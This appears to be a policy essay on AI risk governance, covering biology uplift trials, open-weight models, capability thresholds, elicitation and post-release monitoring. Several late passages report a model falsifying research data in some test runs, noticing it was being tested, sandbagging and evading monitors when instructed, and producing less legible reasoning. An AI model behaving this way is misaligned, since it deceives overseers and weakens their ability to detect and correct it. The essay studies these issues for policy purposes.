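*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an experiment by the research group Active Site, in a Massachusetts laboratory, on whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic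 material.

About four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the sequence, compared with about five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily arise by chance (P = 0.759). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports that the AI group did better in 16 of 17 comparisons. This may indicate a modest benefit, but the same people produced all 17 results, so they are not 17 independent pieces of evidence.

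So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Even if ten people in the AI group and five in the other group had completed the sequence, chance would have remained a plausible explanation. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. But the risk of a rare disaster depends on whether the models made a rare success somewhat more common, and the trial is weak evidence about that.

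*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result for computer-based work. Novices attempted eight sets of problems relevant to biological security, with up to 13 hours allowed for some sets. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets for which the researchers had experts' scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The AI models often did better on their own than novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

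The studies' results probably differ because knowing what to do is different from being able to do it. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR (2026) article by one of the laboratory trial's researchers. But good answers did not give novices manual skill or the ability to recognise that an experiment was going wrong. However, current models are more than a year newer than those in the trial, and neither study shows how much AI would help a trained biologist who lacks only a particular piece of knowledge.

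In the computer-based study, Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting biological information that could be used for good or harm. Some of that information was probably safe to give, since the same facts appear in textbooks, but the result suggests that the filters were not much of an obstacle.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a stronger result, with a fivefold benefit from AI. This is an informed guess about something nobody can test, but it accounts for laboratory skill being one obstacle among several.

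### Open-weight models

Filters, monitoring and identity checks no longer help once people run a downloaded open-weight model themselves. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's older models for under $200. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of the original model is little evidence that the modified versions others make are safe, and that developers should not publish the parameters of the most capable models.

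They acknowledge that such a ban would remove some benefits of open-weight models, which people can run privately, adapt to neglected languages and inspect without a company's permission. A hospital could use one to check its software for flaws without sending the details to anyone. Open models also reduce the power of a few companies to decide who may defend themselves. In 2024, a US government report found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended preparing to act if the models' abilities grew.

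Those abilities have grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber abilities, which would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. In June, Anthropic similarly expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. Restricting a closed model therefore gives defenders only a few months of extra time.

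The American review does not address this. According to Axios, its rules exclude open models and explicitly leave them unrestricted after release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this exclusion will be harder to defend as open models catch up. The exclusion protects small developers and researchers from a secret process, but a hosted model, which its provider can still correct, may then get more scrutiny than an open one that nobody can recall.

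A review before publication would be more useful than a rule about later use. Officials could ask the developer to wait until software companies had fixed the flaws the model can find. However, some of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and an American delay would not apply to them. If only American companies waited, attackers could still download a foreign model, while defenders would have fewer American models.

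### Restricting access and building resilience

Resilience means preparing society so that attacks fail or do less damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects depend more on how fast people and institutions change, so they urge institutional reform. Their position fits the evidence on open-weight models well, because repairs to a network remain in place no matter who builds the next model.

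Those who favour restriction reply that institutions change slowly and attackers will not wait. Both sides have a point. Suppose a flaw exposes 1,000 hospitals, and each week a tenth of those still exposed install the fix. If attackers get a capable model after six weeks, about 530 hospitals are still vulnerable. If restrictions delay this until week 26, about 65 are. But if no hospital installs the fix, the restriction postpones the risk without reducing the number of vulnerable hospitals.

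For cyberattacks, this favours short restrictions, mainly to get defences in place, with access extended to more defenders as quickly as providers can vet them. Keeping a model from most defenders for a year would waste much of the time gained by restricting it.

The case for lasting restrictions is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, because vaccines against a new virus take months to develop and distribute and cannot be sent out like a software update. Few people need detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous, so limiting it to vetted researchers would hinder relatively little legitimate work. Disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment and checks on DNA orders would still be worth paying for, because the restriction will not hold for every model.

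Resilience is easy to neglect because the cost falls on thousands of organisations that do not build AI. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. For grants, it only directs officials to check whether existing programmes have money available for developers of AI that detects flaws. It provides no new money for the staff a rural hospital needs to install the fixes.

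## Why thresholds set at today's capabilities go out of date

The leading developers use capability thresholds to decide which of their models are dangerous enough to restrict. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first thresholds in 2023 and have revised them repeatedly since, partly because their models kept becoming too capable for the tests to measure. A legislature that wrote such thresholds into law would have the same problem but could not revise them every few months.

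### From a harm to a safeguard

Setting a capability threshold takes five steps: name a harm, name the ability that would make it possible, choose a test of that ability, set a pass mark, and decide which safeguards a model needs once it passes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, goes through all five for biological weapons.

The harm in question is a novice making a known biological weapon. OpenAI's working assumption is that such a person mainly lacks laboratory skill, especially the know-how that scientists rarely write down and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It therefore tests whether the model can supply that knowledge. For three of the four tests, the pass mark is roughly the score of an expert who outscores 80 per cent of other experts. For the fourth, it is the score from giving the experts' most common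 answer to each question.

| What the test covers | Questions | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

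OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it. Scored this way, Astra passed three of the four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology. The company could then release Astra only with safeguards such as refusal training, filters and account bans.

Each step depends on judgement. The pass mark for unpublished procedures is based on 12 scientists, so the two or three best of them largely determined it. The assumption about what novices lack could also be wrong. In Active Site's laboratory trial, models that were good at troubleshooting did not make novices noticeably more likely to finish the work.

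OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", covers helping an expert create a new kind of biological threat. Astra passed none of the four tests for it, one of which involves predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. OpenAI set the pass marks for three of the tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them was difficult.

### Thresholds that companies have reached, revised or dropped

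In 2025, OpenAI reduced its capability thresholds to two levels, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones. The same revision moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other company rules, such as limits on political campaigning. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, pointed out that the company had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level.

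OpenAI needed an answer about 16 months later. It had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI reached this view after a few days of test results and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September. By then OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards enough, in its own judgement, to release the model two days later. The threshold gave OpenAI a reason to slow down, but the company was still working out its response after the model already existed.

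Anthropic has changed its approach more. Its first policy, in 2023, matched levels of model capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It activated the third level in May 2025 but never defined the fourth and higher levels in detail.

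In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that scheme. Anthropic (2026) explained that its pre-set levels were "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies might have settled the question, but stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic also argued that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone, and that government action had been slow.

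The explanation about tests is credible, even though it is convenient for a company in a race to drop a promise to pause before it has to keep it. OpenAI's results show the same problem. OpenAI says two of the three biology tests that Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative, and it is considering retiring both.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, lists four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, AI that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. None is about cyberattacks, although Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April because of its cyber abilities. The policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models are safe, but does not fix in advance which tests will show that a model has passed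 a threshold.

Not naming a specific test avoids tying the policy to one that soon becomes useless, but it also makes the policy harder to enforce. Anthropic accepts that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Legislators have the same choice between a rule that goes out of date along with its test and one that largely lets each developer decide whether it applies.

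Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies safeguards before a model reaches one of its thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it kept these thresholds and added lower ones, called Tracked Capability Levels, to give earlier warning. A model that reaches a tracked level gets an assessment and proportionate safeguards (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks, to protect against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

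### Tests that run out of difficult questions

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. A saturated test can still show that a weak model is below a threshold, but it can't show how far a strong one has gone beyond it.

Thresholds go out of date quickly in cybersecurity. OpenAI retired the two tests it had used to identify High capability because its models had saturated them. On ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 per cent even at the lowest effort setting. OpenAI also included SRE-Bench in a system card for the first time. It tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, and Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the problems within four attempts.

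Some of Astra's ExploitBench score may reflect memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. The new test confirmed the rise in ability, but it too will go out of date once later models train on reports of those 20 flaws.

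Testers can avoid saturation by giving the model real, well-protected software to attack, but this is slow and expensive, and the results are open to interpretation. OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a widely used browser and an operating system without expert guidance. Irregular, an outside testing company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

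OpenAI's definition of Critical requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", or new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI chose a cautious reading, but the wording did not require one. A company in a greater hurry could have cited Irregular's results to argue that Astra had not reached Critical.

### How hard the testers try

Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance from a model through prompting, further training or added software. A model's score depends on this effort as well as its ability, so OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on ability.

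The way refusals are counted can also decide whether a model passes a test. On the 60 questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, Astra gave 38 correct answers and declined to answer 16 fully. Counting those 16 as wrong gives 63 per cent, below the pass mark of 80 per cent, while counting them as correct gives 90 per cent. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its totals, which would give 86 per cent. The 63 per cent figure describes what an ordinary user gets, while the other two are better guides to what somebody could get after removing the refusals.

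Results also depend on how long a test runs. In the browser exercise, Astra worked with up to 64 subordinate agents and took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, so it would have failed a test that stopped after a day. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official release.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the setup can matter. It tests reasoning, not danger, by requiring a system to work out how to solve unfamiliar interactive environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that when the test launched, humans could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1 per cent. If a regulator had adopted the test that month as a measure of general problem-solving, a pass mark of 80 per cent would have seemed safely out of reach.

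Eight months later, OpenAI's updated GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models (ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). The same model would have avoided the safeguards on the first score and triggered them on the second.

The standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapted one gives a better idea of what a determined user could achieve. A safety rule should rely on the higher score, because attackers can choose their own software. But the result then depends on how much work the developer puts into its setup, and a developer that wants to avoid extra duties has a reason to do less. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup,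 one point below the imaginary threshold. A modest amount of adaptation might well take the model over it.

### Abilities that arrive after the test

A developer can test only the tools that exist at the time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it updated the model's safety report to cover "dots", a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously can attempt things that a chatbot cannot, even if both use the same model.

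OpenAI could update its own report because it had built the agents. It knows less about the products that other firms make with its models, and Ion Stoica pointed to this gap when he argued against relying on tests before release. The gap also grows over time. Anthropic notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy in 2023, but by early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and operate computers.

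For one of its Critical-level biology tests, OpenAI gives Astra access to specialised programs that analyse proteins and DNA. If somebody publishes a better program next year, Astra could score higher without any retraining. A capability threshold therefore needs a rule for when to retest the model, such as whenever the developer adds a major tool. Somebody also has to watch for new tools that others release.

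### Models that recognise a test

Tests of behaviour can also mislead because a model may act differently when its situation looks artificial. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, tested Astra in six simulated settings before its release. In one, a research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower rate could mean that Astra is more honest or that it is better at recognising a test.

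Apollo could not tell which. Astra's written reasoning referred to being in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, against 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of how well the model would behave elsewhere. To its credit, OpenAI published that conclusion in its safety report.

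For a capability threshold, the equivalent problem is "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. Astra was following instructions, so the result is not evidence that it hid any ability in the biology tests, but it does make a low score less reassuring. Testers have relied on a model's written reasoning to find out why it failed, and Astra's is often shorter and less informative than its predecessor's.

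High scores are more trustworthy in this respect, since a model cannot demonstrate a skill it lacks, although it may have memorised the answers. A regulator could reasonably require safeguards on the basis of a high score, but ask for more evidence before concluding from a low score that the model lacks the skill.

### From one laboratory to a free download

AI abilities can spread quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a model available only to its own staff could find and exploit unknown software flaws at the Critical level. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to the public with safeguards. It also gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work and planned to extend that access to other defenders.

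Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with Astra's September abilities in March or April 2027. The same estimate implies that the abilities OpenAI first treated as High in February 2026 were available to download by August or September, about when Astra came out.

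The lag is an average across cyber tests, so a particular skill could spread faster or more slowly. Leading open-weight developers might also stop publishing their best models. But a plan that depends on a longer lag would be risky. Six or seven months is a short time for a legislature, so a bill introduced when only one company has an ability could easily become law after that ability is available to everyone.

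The safeguards on hosted models would still be worth keeping at that stage, because many offenders use whatever is convenient and a hosted service can run a large model faster than most people's own machines can. But the threshold, which at first keeps a rare ability away from attackers, would by then only make that ability less convenient to misuse.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

Any fixed threshold covers more models as abilities spread. Suppose only models that score at least 60 on some test can give real help in designing a dangerous virus. The best model today scores 62, and the best models improve by ten points a year. If the law sets the threshold at 60, it covers one or two companies at first. In two years the best model scores 82, and the law also covers every developer less than two years behind. The regulator then has a long list of models and can't tell from the threshold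 which ones deserve attention first.

A relative threshold keeps the list of covered models short. If the law instead covers models within five points of the best one, today's model is no longer covered after six months, when the best score passes 67. That model can still help somebody design a virus. A new model scoring 62 that a small company releases in the seventh month would never be covered.

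The AI Act's test for high-impact capabilities compares a model with "the most advanced" ones, so a model can stop meeting the test as newer models improve. Koessler and colleagues note that the British government's first definition of frontier AI referred to "today's most advanced models", and that a later version dropped "today's". In June 2024 they gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 as examples of the frontier, and neither would qualify now. The Act's compute threshold reduces this problem, except for efficient models that fall below it.

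The Commission also needs a way to tell which models are the most advanced. To help, its research service, the Joint Research Centre, published six outside studies in October 2025. They include a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities and an assessment of what safety benchmarks can contribute.

Anthropic's policy contains both kinds of threshold. To judge whether a model helps with new kinds of weapon, Anthropic compares it with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. Because this baseline is fixed, the comparison captures the total effect of many small increases in danger. If a developer instead compares each new model only with the one before, ten small increases can add up to a large one without any model crossing the threshold.

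Other parts of the policy depend on competitors. Anthropic promises that if it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it still believes it has a significant lead. It may also justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models pose the same risk. If that argument is a major part of the justification, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the decision.

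Anthropic's reason for the exception is that if careful companies stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. That is a fair argument for a single company, which cannot bind its rivals. But if every company reasons this way, they can all relax their safeguards once they have the same ability, without any of their models becoming safer. A law can bind all the companies it reaches, so it has less need for such an exception.

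A relative threshold works well for choosing which models experts examine for new dangers, because those dangers usually appear first in the leading models. Safeguards against a known danger should instead depend on a fixed level of ability. They should end when the danger has receded, for example because software companies have fixed the flaws a model can find, not simply because somebody has built a stronger model.

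### Margins, reviews and forecasts

One way to allow for unreliable tests is to act before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind does this with its tracked levels, and OpenAI did it when it tightened security while it could not yet rule out Critical capability. In the ARC-AGI-3 example, a ten-point margin would have lowered the mark from 80 to 70 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score would have passed it by 0.3 points.

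That margin could only have been chosen in hindsight, because nobody could have known in March that the two setups would differ by almost 30 points. A margin wide enough for every case would restrict many harmless models and inconvenience honest users, as overcautious filters already do. To choose a sensible margin, a regulator would need to know how much a score usually rises with better elicitation and how scores relate to real harm, and nobody knows either for most dangerous abilities.

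Regular reviews are easier to arrange. Since February 2026, Anthropic has published five versions of its policy, and it plans to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. That analysis matters more than the regular reports because companies don't release models on a fixed schedule. OpenAI went from its first model rated High in cybersecurity to its first rated Critical in about seven months, so a yearly review like California's could miss an entire level.

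An independent party also needs to carry out the review, since a company allowed to rewrite its own thresholds can loosen them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic requires an outside review if a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. It also requires one if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it. Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews. The auditors promised under the White House accord could begin to fill this gap once they have common standards.

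Forecasts could give regulators more warning. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal from the third meeting of a taskforce made up of the Commission and companies that have signed the EU's code of practice. Each provider would estimate when its future models may exceed the highest level of systemic risk reached by any of its existing models. The Commission is also considering combined industry forecasts based on trends in computing capacity, efficiency and data.

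Combined forecasts would be particularly useful, because a regulator could prepare for an ability without knowing which company will develop it first. A provider's own forecast is less dependable, because an early date could invite closer supervision and a late one could help justify spending less on safeguards. The Commission would need to compare past forecasts with what happened, and no such record exists yet. It would also need risk levels that mean the same thing at every company, because otherwise it could not combine one provider's forecast of a "higher tier" with another's.

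### Limits on risk instead of ability

A risk threshold avoids some of these problems because the acceptable amount of harm need not change when models improve. Suppose a regulator accepts at most a one-in-10,000 chance each year that an attack with a dangerous virus succeeds only because of a model's help. If 50 people a year seriously attempt such an attack, the model can raise each person's chance of success by at most about two in a million. If cheaper equipment brings the number of attempts to 500, the limit on that increase falls to about two in ten million. The regulator then has a reason to lower the capability threshold, even though the acceptable risk is the same.

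The example also shows why nobody can apply such a limit directly. Even the laboratory trial of novices could have missed a doubling of the success rate, and no feasible trial could measure an increase of two in a million. Experts would have to estimate that increase, as well as the number of people who would try, which nobody knows. Their estimates of each could easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

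Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without settling them. They still think thresholds help, because a company that has stated in advance how much risk it accepts will find it harder to justify accepting more when a profitable model is ready. Someone also has to weigh possible harms against benefits, decide how much safeguards may cost and choose how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues regard these as choices about what society will accept, so they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to make them. Aviation and nuclear regulators have had numerical risk limits for decades, but no regulator has yet set one for general-purpose AI.

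A related idea is to agree on common risk categories. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened for experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Each tier would correspond to a range of expected harm, and developers would specify in advance what they would do if a system reached it. It is hard to say now whether OpenAI's High level in biology is stricter than Anthropic's first weapons threshold, because the companies use different definitions and evidence. Common tiers would make the comparison possible and show the public how much risk it is being asked to accept.

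The tiers depend on the same risk estimates that nobody can yet make reliably, and Caputo and colleagues say a complete standard will take further work. The tiers would also have to separate frequent small harms from rare catastrophes, because the two can have the same expected harm but call for different responses.

### Watching models after release

Monitoring models in use can reveal capabilities that testing missed. If a provider sees users achieving something its testers could not, it can tighten safeguards without waiting for the next review. When OpenAI released Astra, it began checking the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour whenever customers let the model use tools. OpenAI has separate systems for detecting misuse.

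Monitoring models during training and testing is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its training and test runs takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A large developer can afford that, but a small one with thin profits would find it harder.

Monitoring also depends on being able to follow what a model is doing. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning does, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. If later models continue in this direction, OpenAI expects to have much less confidence in its current methods. It is studying alternatives, including detectors that read a model's internal activity directly, but is unsure whether they will be enough.

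Even good monitoring detects misuse only once it has begun, and it does not cover open-weight models that people run themselves.
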